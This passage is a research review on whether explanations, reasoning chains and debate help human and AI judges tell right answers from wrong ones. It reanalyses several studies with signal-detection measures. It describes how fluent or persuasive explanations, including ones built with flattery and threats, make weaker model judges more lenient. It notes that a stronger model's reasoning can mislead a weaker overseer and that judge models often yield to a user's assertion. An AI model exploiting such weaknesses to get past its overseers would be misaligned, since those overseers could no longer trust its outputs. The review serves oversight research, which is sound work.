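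Trouche and colleagues then changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which can't be determined. They showed people the same two arguments, but the one for "yes" was no longer valid. Only 1 of the 26 people who had correctly said "can't be determined" switched to "yes". People in both versions started with the same intuitive answer and read the same words, so the validity of the argument probably explains most of the difference. If we treat a reader's change of mind as evidence for "yes", its likelihood ratio is about 11, but this is rough because it depends on the one person who switched wrongly.

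Confidence made little difference to who changed their mind. In a larger version of the experiment, 42% of the more confident people who gave the usual wrong answer switched after reading the good argument, compared with 36% of the less confident. This difference was not statistically significant.

Trouche and colleagues also gave the Linda problem to students who answered it alone and then discussed it in groups of three to five. The share who answered correctly rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in which somebody had solved it at the start adopted the right answer, and in five of them a single student persuaded everyone else. The count of 11 excludes one group that had a correct member but gave a different answer because, it argued, someone such as a widower might be neither married nor unmarried.

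By comparison, the models in Wu and colleagues' study often failed to adopt a correct answer even when one of them already had it. This difference doesn't show that people are better at recognising good arguments, because a proof for an eight-player puzzle is much longer than the one-sentence explanation a student can give for the Linda problem.

The students then worked alone on two new problems, one with the same structure and one changed so that the right answer was "can't be determined". Thirty-nine percent solved both, although only 22% had solved the original problem alone. Some students had therefore learned how to solve such problems rather than just learning the answer.

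Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the counterintuitive right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

Mercier argues that people are better at evaluating arguments than at producing them, so they reason better when they disagree with others. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, similarly concludes that discussion improves a group's performance when its members share an incentive, disagree, and argue in an open-minded but somewhat adversarial way.

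Good arguments do not always persuade people, however. Trouche and colleagues had groups of 10-year-olds discuss three arithmetic problems. On two of them, groups adopted the right answer in 14 of the 15 cases where a member had found it. The third was about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The collector makes €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than it sold for feels like a loss. Only 8 of the 13 groups where a member had found the right answer adopted it. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who were right could add up the transactions but found it hard to explain why the other answer was wrong.

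## What judges do with and without reasons

A judge that reads reasons may accept more of the right answers because the reasons help it recognise them, or because they make it more likely to accept any answer. Accuracy can rise or fall in either case, so an experimenter can't tell from accuracy which happened. The experimenter needs to measure both how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how easily it accepts an answer.

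### Discriminability and the decision criterion

Both measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. They start from two rates. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. Discriminability, $d'$, and the decision criterion, $c$, are

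$$d' = z(\text{CRR}) - z(\text{IRR}) \qquad\qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{CRR}) + z(\text{IRR})\right]$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, 16% into about −1 and 2.3% into about −2. A judge that rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a $d'$ of 0, however strict it is. A positive $c$ means the judge leans towards rejecting answers, and a negative $c$ towards accepting them.

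Suppose a judge rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones without seeing reasons, and 50% of wrong answers and 2.3% of right ones after reading them. These invented figures keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminability, $d'$ | 2 | 2 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0 | −1 |
| Accuracy if 25% of the answers are right | 84% | 62% |
| Accuracy if 50% of the answers are right | 84% | 74% |
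| Accuracy if 90% of the answers are right | 84% | 93% |

Seeing reasons doesn't make the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It makes the judge accept more of both, and whether this raises accuracy depends on how many of the answers are right. Reasons would therefore appear to help in a test with easy questions and to hurt in one with hard questions.

A reason that only lowers the judge's criterion is therefore no help, because an instruction to be more lenient would have had the same effect. The judge used to be about 5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, and is now only about twice as likely. Its rejections are more informative, since it now rejects so few right answers, but it is less useful to someone who relies on it to catch mistakes.

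The formulas assume that the judge's impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width. If the widths differ, a change in the criterion alone can look like a small change in discriminability.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. Without explanations, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones on average. The $z$ values are −0.192 and −0.729, so $d'$ is 0.54 and $c$ is −0.46. When a short explanation came with each answer, the models rejected 29.7% of wrong answers and 12.6% of right ones. The $z$ values are −0.533 and −1.146, so $d'$ is 0.61 and $c$ is −0.84. With explanations, the models were considerably more lenient, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed.

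### Weak and strong judges on factual questions

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how judges are affected by reading all the reasoning a model wrote before answering. Several models answered 500 questions from each of four sets, two about facts and two about mathematics. Ten models then judged the answers, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning included. Judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a rejection in this study may mean only that the judge was unsure.

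On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, only 23.2% of answers by the small model Qwen3-8B were right. When Qwen3-8B also judged the answers, its agreement with the truth fell from 58.2% to 33.2% once it saw the reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, was the judge, agreement rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues conclude that fluent reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong judges use it more selectively and can sometimes find its errors.

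The paper defines overconfidence as the share of all items on which the judge accepts a wrong answer. Dividing this by the share of answers that are wrong gives the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, which is needed to calculate $d'$. The same method works for right answers that the judge rejects. The table gives the results for four judges, first without and then with the reasoning.

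| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → 0.64 |

Claude improved by becoming stricter. After reading the reasoning, it rejected 44% of the right answers, compared with 9% before. Being stricter helped because 76.8% of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been more accurate than Claude was without the reasoning. If half of the answers had been right, the same change in rejection rates would have lowered Claude's accuracy from 81% to 74%.

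None of the four judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Only 116 of the answers were right, so the declines in $d'$ could be due to chance, but the changes in the criterion for Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude are much too large to be chance. On these questions, the weak judge became more lenient and two of the strong ones became stricter. This difference isn't evidence that the strong judges got more information from the reasoning.

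Agreement with the truth can be misleading when most answers are right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it could read the reasoning. But 94% of the answers were right, and the judge had begun to accept nearly all answers. It accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers without the reasoning and 26 with it. The judge became more lenient on both sets, which raised its agreement by 19 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 25 on the other set.

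### A balanced test in mathematics

Tu and colleagues removed the effect of the mix of right and wrong answers by taking 70 of each from MATH500, a set of competition math problems. Again, the figures before the arrow are for answers alone.

| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted, of 70 | Right answers rejected, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% → 57.9% | 37 → 59 | 8 → 0 |
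| Qwen3-14B | 80.0% → 56.4% | 24 → 61 | 4 → 0 |
| Llama3-8B | 52.9% → 63.6% | 52 → 49 | 14 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.6% → 56.4% | 58 → 61 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% → 90.0% | 1 → 6 | 5 → 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6% → 62.1% | 49 → 38 | 2 → 15 |

Five of the six judges gave fewer correct verdicts when they could read the reasoning. The exception was Llama3-8B, a weak judge that had been close to guessing without it. Claude and DeepSeek gave only two or three fewer correct verdicts, which means little, but Qwen3-14B fell from 112 to 79.

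The table also complicates the division into weak and strong judges. Tu and colleagues classed judges by their size and by how well they answered factual questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 counts as strong by that standard, yet it accepted 58 of the 70 wrong solutions before reading any reasoning. A judge can know many facts and still be poor at spotting wrong answers in mathematics, at least when it has to give a verdict without first writing out any working, as Tu and colleagues required.

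### When the author is as strong as the judge

Qwen3-8B wrote all the reasoning in the results so far. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning instead, the strong judges lost their advantage. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions items correctly. GPT-4o accepted 17% of its wrong answers when they came without reasoning and 87% when they came with it. Claude's acceptance rate rose from 12% to 63%.

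Besides the shift in criterion, both judges became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o's $d'$ fell from about 2.5 to 0.7, and Claude's from about 2.6 to 0.4. Claude also rejected more right answers, 22% compared with 8% before, so it became worse at judging both right and wrong answers. Before reading the reasoning, both judges could evidently tell most right answers from wrong ones using what they already knew, and they would have done far better to keep relying on that.

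Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong. If so, a judge's strength relative to the model that wrote the reasoning matters more than its absolute strength. This would be a problem for scalable oversight, where the judge is by definition the weaker model. However, the comparison involves only a few models, and the two that wrote the reasoning differ in reasoning style as well as strength.

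Judges also seem to be misled by their own answers. In another test, Qwen models rated their answers immediately after giving them, and accepted about as many as when they rated the same answers and reasoning as outside judges. Qwen3-8B, for example, accepted 61.4% as its own judge and 61.7% as an outside one.

### Interrupting the reasoning

Tu and colleagues also altered the reasoning to see what influenced the judges. They added four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, at the start or end of the reasoning. In other versions, they made some of these statements false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100. None of these changes affects whether the answer is right. The table shows the share of answers that each judge accepted on a set of Natural Questions items where 44.8% of the answers were right.

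| Judge | Original reasoning | True statements at the end | True statements at the start | One of those at the start made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 86.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 39.2% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Most of the effect came from the interruption itself. Making one statement false lowered acceptance a little further for Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o, but adding more false statements had no consistent effect. Interruptions at the start had a larger effect than those at the end, perhaps because something odd in the first lines makes a judge less likely to accept everything after it.

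Tu and colleagues take these results to show that both fluency and factual accuracy influence judges. The figures also show that this influence has little to do with whether the answer is right. With the true statements at the start, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1% of the answers, so it must have rejected at least 97% of the right ones. Tu and colleagues report only the overall acceptance rates for this test, so $d'$ can't be calculated for the other judges. Judges seem to treat an odd passage in the reasoning as evidence against the answer, which is sensible when the passage is part of the argument but a mistake when it is an unrelated fact, such as the number of bones in the human body.

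### Explanations of answers about images

Cai and colleagues controlled the explanations more tightly. They changed the explanation for each item while keeping its image, question and answer the same. The images were medical scans, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini supplied 84 right and 96 wrong answers, and the wrong ones were its own mistakes. Each judge saw the image and rated the answer as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect.

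There were five kinds of explanation. A plain explanation was a short justification that GPT-5.4 mini wrote after answering. A step-by-step explanation was the reasoning it wrote together with the answer. For a persuasive explanation, it rewrote the step-by-step reasoning using one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to authority. The other two kinds were controls. An empty explanation used general phrases about examining the image carefully but mentioned nothing in the image, and a mismatched explanation came from a different question in the same field. The table shows averages over the 14 judges.

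| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in $c$ | Change in $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step explanation | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

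The share of wrong answers that judges rejected fell by 12.7 points when they saw plain explanations and by 13.8 points when they saw step-by-step ones. Accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate even though it rejected fewer wrong answers.

The average change in discriminability was close to zero in every row. The confidence interval for plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. The changes in the criterion for the first three kinds of explanation were clearly different from zero, and 12 of the 14 judges moved in the same direction.

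The controls help explain the shift. Empty explanations lowered acceptance slightly, so the judges weren't just responding to the presence of text. Mismatched explanations made every judge much stricter, so the judges could evidently tell whether an explanation supported its answer, but this added strictness applied about equally to right and wrong answers. The judges used the explanation as evidence about the answer, and it was poor evidence because GPT-5.4 mini could write good explanations for both right and wrong answers.

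Judges accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect when they saw them again with a plain, step-by-step or persuasive explanation. They accepted 10% when the explanation was empty, which roughly indicates how often a judge would change its verdict for reasons unrelated to the explanation, such as the order of the options.

Persuasive techniques added nothing on average. Three models rated how much rhetoric each technique produced, and the ratings did not correlate with how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. Threats cut the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and an explanation that simply packed in information cut it by 14.4. An honest model that explains its own wrong answer therefore misleads judges about as much as one that intends to.

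### Judges that can answer the question themselves

The judges found these questions hard, answering only 52% correctly on their own. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easy questions, on which the judges averaged 93%, and paired each with a deliberately wrong answer. The judges rejected 84% of these answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. Knowing the answer helped, but even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which could answer all 70 questions, rejected about 6 points fewer wrong answers when they came with a persuasive explanation. Because the easy set contains no right answers, we can't tell whether the explanations made the judges worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones or only more willing to accept any answer.

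In another test, Cai and colleagues tried to direct the judges to the evidence. The questions were about objects in everyday scenes, and a red box marked the object that the answer named. The judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation, and 50.3% with both an explanation and the box. The box barely changed the share of right answers they rejected. The judges seem to have treated the box as another sign that an answer was right, when they could have used it to spot wrong answers.

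### Two exceptions and some remedies

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more lenient on the main set, for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter, by about the same amount whether the explanation was plain, step-by-step, persuasive or empty. The content of the explanations apparently had little effect on its judgments, which protected it from bad explanations but also kept it from benefiting from good ones.

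GPT-5.6 Luna did improve. With plain explanations, it rejected 38.5% of wrong answers, up from 28.1%, and 16.7% of right ones, down from 22.6%, and its $d'$ rose by 0.50. But its $d'$ also rose by 0.29 with empty explanations, so perhaps only part of the gain came from the content of the explanations. With 180 items, each of these $d'$ values has a standard error of about 0.2, and the difference between the two gains could easily be chance. On the separate set of everyday scenes, Luna became more lenient, like the others.

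The exceptions can't be explained simply by how strong the judges are. The eight models that anyone can download were the most affected, and their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points. But Luna answered only 47% of the questions correctly by itself, which is below the average for the judges. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, 74%, and still lost 8 points with plain explanations.

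Cai and colleagues tried five remedies on ten of the judges, each a single sentence added to the instructions. Two warned the judge that the explanation might bias or persuade it, and another told it to summarise the explanation first. The other two worked best. Telling the judge to be conservative in accepting answers raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to the rate with persuasive explanations alone, and telling it to work out its own answer before judging raised it by 13%.

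The results varied a lot. The instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points, above its rate without explanations, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point. Such an instruction mainly targets the judge's criterion for accepting an answer, so it can undo the leniency without making the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Telling the judge to solve the problem first is more promising in principle because it gives the judge independent evidence, but a judge that can solve the problem reliably has less need of the explanation.

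### Challenging a model's own answer

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested judges that had already given an answer. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from five sets, including LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning about short texts. The experimenters then challenged each model with a conflicting answer from another model. The model's own answer was right in about half of the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

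The challenge contained the other model's full reasoning, the same reasoning with half the sentences cut, or just the answer. In a fourth condition, the model saw the question afresh with both answers side by side and chose between them. In a fifth, the challenge simply stated, in a conversational style, what the answer should be. The $d'$ and $c$ values in the table come from the average acceptance rates and are rough because the models differed widely.

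| Form of the challenge | Wrong challenges accepted | Right challenges accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| Half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| "The answer should be…" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 0.77 | −1.08 |

More reasoning made the models accept more challenges, both right and wrong. Kim and Khashabi subtract the acceptance rate for wrong challenges from the rate for right ones, and by this measure full reasoning does better than a bare answer, 21 points against 15. The advantage nearly disappears when measured by $d'$. A gap between two percentages tends to be wider when both are near 50% than when both are low, so a more lenient judge can show a wider gap without being better at telling right challenges from wrong ones.

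Models accepted about a quarter of the challenges that gave only an answer but 84.5% of the conversational assertions, although neither kind contained an argument. The answer-only challenge was a request to assess "the following reasoning" followed by just a letter, which may have made the lack of reasons conspicuous. The conversational assertion sounded like a correction from a user. Researchers who compare answers with and without reasons therefore have to keep the wording the same, or they may measure the effect of the phrasing.

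Models resisted wrong challenges better when they judged both answers side by side than when a user put the same reasoning to them in conversation. Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4o mini, also accepted fewer challenges overall. Kim and Khashabi advise users who want a reliable verdict to present both answers for evaluation in a new session. The average $d'$ supports this advice, but the difference is small (0.64 side by side and 0.54 in conversation).

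All of these figures are complicated by the fact that the models had already answered the questions. A model that was right probably had better grounds for its answer than a model that was wrong, and would be less likely to change it whatever the challenge contained. Part of each $d'$ therefore measures the model's own knowledge. But Kim and Khashabi found some sign that the quality of the reasoning matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both sides' reasoning in 319 cases. When a model changed its answer, the challenger's reasoning scored slightly higher on average than the model's own. When a model kept its answer, its own reasoning scored 2.6 points higher out of 25.

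### Human judges and reasons on both sides

People may be no better protected. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how plausible answers to questions about everyday life were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Half of the 100 questions were about social situations and half about general knowledge, and each had one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote a reason for and a reason against every answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was a bedroom. The reason for it was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and the reason against it was that people often share one.

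When people saw reasons, the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers shrank in every condition. It should have grown if the reasons helped them tell the answers apart.

| Reasons shown with the answer | Rating gap, social situations | Rating gap, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| For | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Against | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Reasons in favour raised people's ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point. They also lowered the ratings of right answers, even though nobody had argued against them. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for an obvious answer makes people wonder whether it is only plausible. The language models in the study instead gave right answers higher ratings when they read a reason in favour.

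Giving judges reasons for both sides did not restore the original gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers. Ratings of right answers fell by about 0.7 points on both sets, while ratings of wrong answers hardly changed. A strong case and a weak case each become one paragraph of similar length and confidence, so people who read both may conclude that both sides have some merit. The reasons were fixed texts, so neither could be revised to rebut the other.

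The ratings without reasons came from an earlier study, so a difference between the two groups of participants may account for part of the change. A gap in average ratings also isn't the same as $d'$, which depends on both the gap and how much the ratings vary. Still, the participants in this experiment were judging matters of common sense, on which they needed no help.

### What carries over to logic puzzles

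None of these four studies uses puzzles about liars, which differ from most of the studies' questions in what can count as a reason. In Palta and colleagues' questions, a reason works by raising a circumstance that might be true, such as that the bedroom is shared. A knights-and-knaves puzzle consists only of the statements and the hint, so a reason can't add circumstances and is valid only if it follows from what is given.

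Factual questions also differ in that checking the reasoning takes the same knowledge as answering the question. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, a model has to name the woman in the video for the Green Day song "21 Guns". It places the song on the wrong album, states that a fan took part in the video, and gives the wrong name. Each step is a claim from memory, so a judge without knowledge of the song can't test any of the reasoning. In the four-player puzzle, by contrast, a judge can tell from the rules alone that the step "Olivia lies, so she is the spy" fails.

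So there is good reason to expect that explanations could improve discriminability on puzzles when they didn't on facts or images, but only if the judge checks them. The steps of a mathematical solution can also be checked, yet most judges did worse on the balanced MATH set when they could read them. Tu and colleagues' judges had to give a one-word verdict immediately, and Cai and colleagues ran theirs at the lowest reasoning setting each model offered. A judge under these conditions has little opportunity to test Peter's statement against an assignment of roles. It can detect whether an argument reads well, and the studies show judges doing little more than that.

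Letting the judge think first may not be enough to keep explanations from misleading it. Cai and colleagues also asked judges to reason before the verdict, and explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers. But the questions were about images, where more thought helps little if the judge has misread the picture. On a puzzle, the judge could use the extra thought to test each statement.

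When a puzzle has only one solution, a judge can check without an explanation whether an answer gives every player's role correctly, so any benefit from reasons should appear mainly in answers about a single player.

A flawed argument can also lead a judge to reject a right answer. The judges in both studies rejected many right answers because the reasoning given for them was irrelevant or interrupted. A puzzle judge with the same habit would reject the true claim that Olivia is a knave if the only argument for it was that she is lying. Tu and colleagues note that models trained mainly on their final answers may give right answers with flawed reasoning.

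A direct test would show judges the same claims about single players with no reason, with the reasons a model gave, and with reasons from another puzzle. It would report the rejection rates for right and wrong claims separately. For a judge with a $d'$ of about 1, roughly 700 right and 700 wrong claims would be enough to measure a change of 0.3 in $d'$ with a standard error of 0.1. Half of the judges could be allowed to work through the statements before giving a verdict, while the rest answered at once. Comparing the two groups would show whether reasons help only the judges that check them.

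## What changes when an opponent can reply

A judge who reads only one side's explanation has to find its flaws alone. An opponent who can solve the problem and wants the explanation to fail can point them out. For example, if a rationale for the four-player puzzle wrongly made Olivia the spy and Peter a knight, an opponent could reply that this contradicts Peter's statement. The judge would still have to check the reply but wouldn't have to work out where to look.

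An opponent's reply is useful because the judge can check it. An opponent who wants to win will object to right answers too, so an objection the judge can't test may be about as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Obfuscated arguments cause this problem because the honest side can't identify the wrong step. An opponent could make a judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only make it more likely to reject both.

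### Hidden passages and visible problems

In the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns, and the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with language models as debaters. The debaters could read a long passage that the judge could not see. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly with a debate and 48% without one, while human judges answered 88% and 60% correctly.

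Part of that gain probably came from debaters quoting the passage. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. A judge of a logic puzzle has all the facts from the start, so it can't benefit from quotes.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. On these tasks, the judge was a weaker model than the debaters but could see the whole problem. The results were mixed, and debate improved on consultancy by less than it had in reading comprehension.

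### A critic that may agree

The most detailed evidence on logic comes from the post that Elasky and colleagues rewrote in June 2026. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution, reasons about it and either agrees or disagrees. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Neither debater has to argue against its own conclusion.

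Elasky and colleagues compared this debate with three other formats. In the first, open consultancy, the proposer explains its own solution over several turns with no critic. In the second, the judge sees only the proposer's solution. In the third, the judge also sees the critic's opening, with no further speeches.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. For each of the two groups,

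$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + f + m}$$

For right answers, $h$ is the number of right answers the judge accepts, $f$ is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and $m$ is the number of right answers it rejects. For wrong answers, $h$ is the number of wrong answers it rejects, $f$ is the number of right answers it rejects, and $m$ is the number of wrong answers it accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for right and wrong answers, and a perfect judge scores 1.

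The logic tasks were the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75 of the 120 puzzles. After a debate, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash accepted all 75 right answers and 10 of the 45 wrong ones. Its $F_1$ was $150/160 = 0.94$ for right answers and $70/80 = 0.875$ for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.906. After consultancy, its macro-F1 was 0.766 because it accepted 22 of the wrong answers.

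| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
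| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as more successful than consultancy in five of the eight rows. Debate did not reliably help the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics or code, and it did not help gpt-oss-20B on code.

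On mathematics, debate's advantage depends on which format it is compared with. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 0.064, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. In that case, the proposer's extra speeches made the judge worse, and debate only brought it back to its solution-only level. On logic, debate beat every format without a critic by at least 0.14.

### A useful objection and a wasted one

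Two transcripts from the code tasks show how a judge can use or waste a critic's objection. In the first, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program accepted totals from 3 upwards. When the judge saw only the program, it traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, found no mistake and accepted the program.

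In the debate, the critic argued that a tree with $n$ nodes has a total of at least $2n - 1$. The judge, now knowing what to check, worked out the bound for itself, tried an input that neither debater had used, and rejected the program.

In the second transcript, a program should have printed 1 for an input of 0 but printed 4. The critic pointed to this input but wrongly claimed that the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied that the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

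Critics make mistakes too. One traced a correct program, skipped a line that updated a counter, and declared the program wrong. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Critics objected to a correct solution in 3.0% to 10.7% of code tasks, but in less than 2% of logic tasks. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false trace of a program is easier to make plausible than a false rule about grids, because anyone can check the rule against several worked examples. Knights-and-knaves puzzles may resemble the grids, since a judge can check a claimed contradiction against a short list of statements.

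### The dispute over macro-F1

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. Judges tend to agree with a lone consultant, and macro-F1 penalises a judge that gives the same verdict nearly every time. Suppose half the answers are right and two judges guess at random. The one that accepts half the answers has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while the one that accepts 90% has about 0.40. Neither can tell right answers from wrong ones, so the difference reflects only how often each judge accepts.

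Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because plain accuracy has the opposite bias. If 60.8% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything scores 60.8% on accuracy but only 0.378 on macro-F1.

They accepted the commenter's point and made two further checks. For the code tasks with the larger Qwen models, they calculated how a random judge would score if it accepted answers as often as the real judge did. The random judge would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a difference of about 1 point, compared with 14 points for the real judge.

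They also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A judge that guesses scores 50% on average, no matter how often it accepts. On logic, debate raised balanced accuracy over consultancy by 14.0 points for the Gemini pair and 13.1 for the Opus pair. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 6.3 to 22.1 points and 4.8 to 21.2, but both exclude zero. In the three rows they don't count as successes, the changes ranged from −0.7 to 2.3 points, and none was significant.

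Balanced accuracy can change even if a judge only becomes stricter or more lenient. Discriminability, $d'$, is a better check and can be calculated from the error rates in the May 2026 preprint by Elasky and colleagues. The values below are approximate, especially for Opus, which judged only 119 answers.

| Judge | What it read | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
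| Opus 4.5, logic | Solution only | 60% | 35% | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Opus 4.5, logic | Consultancy | 30% | 4% | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| Opus 4.5, logic | Full debate | 53% | 1% | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | Solution only | 35% | 6% | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | Consultancy | 39% | 5% | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | Full debate | 67% | 5% | 2.1 | −0.6 |

Debate raised discriminability ($d'$) for both judges, so the commenter's objection doesn't explain the gains. One-sided explanations of facts and images had mostly shifted the judges' criterion and left $d'$ nearly unchanged. With a critic, these judges rejected many more wrong answers than they did after consultancy, but hardly any more right ones.

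The Opus rows also show that macro-F1 can barely change even when a model's judgements change substantially. Opus 4.5 scored 0.621 when it saw only the solution and 0.615 after consultancy, but its rejections fell from 25 to 3 of the 72 right answers and from 28 to 14 of the 47 wrong ones. The proposer's explanation helped it recognise correct solutions but also led it to accept more incorrect ones.

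### Is it a debate if the critic can agree?

The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary, and that the method looked more like a grader with extra help. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate isn't adversarial. They let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, since the consultant also chooses its own answer.

The 2026 experiment can tell us only a limited amount about the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which the debaters always compete. In the experiment, a critic that thinks the solution is right can say so, so the judge rarely faces a determined attack on a right answer. The judge rejected right answers at a low rate, but that rate might be higher under such attacks.

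Elasky and colleagues plan to train models on both versions. In the version where the critic may agree, debaters would gain or lose reward only when they disagree, except that both would lose reward if they agreed on a wrong answer. This would discourage a critic from agreeing just to avoid an argument.
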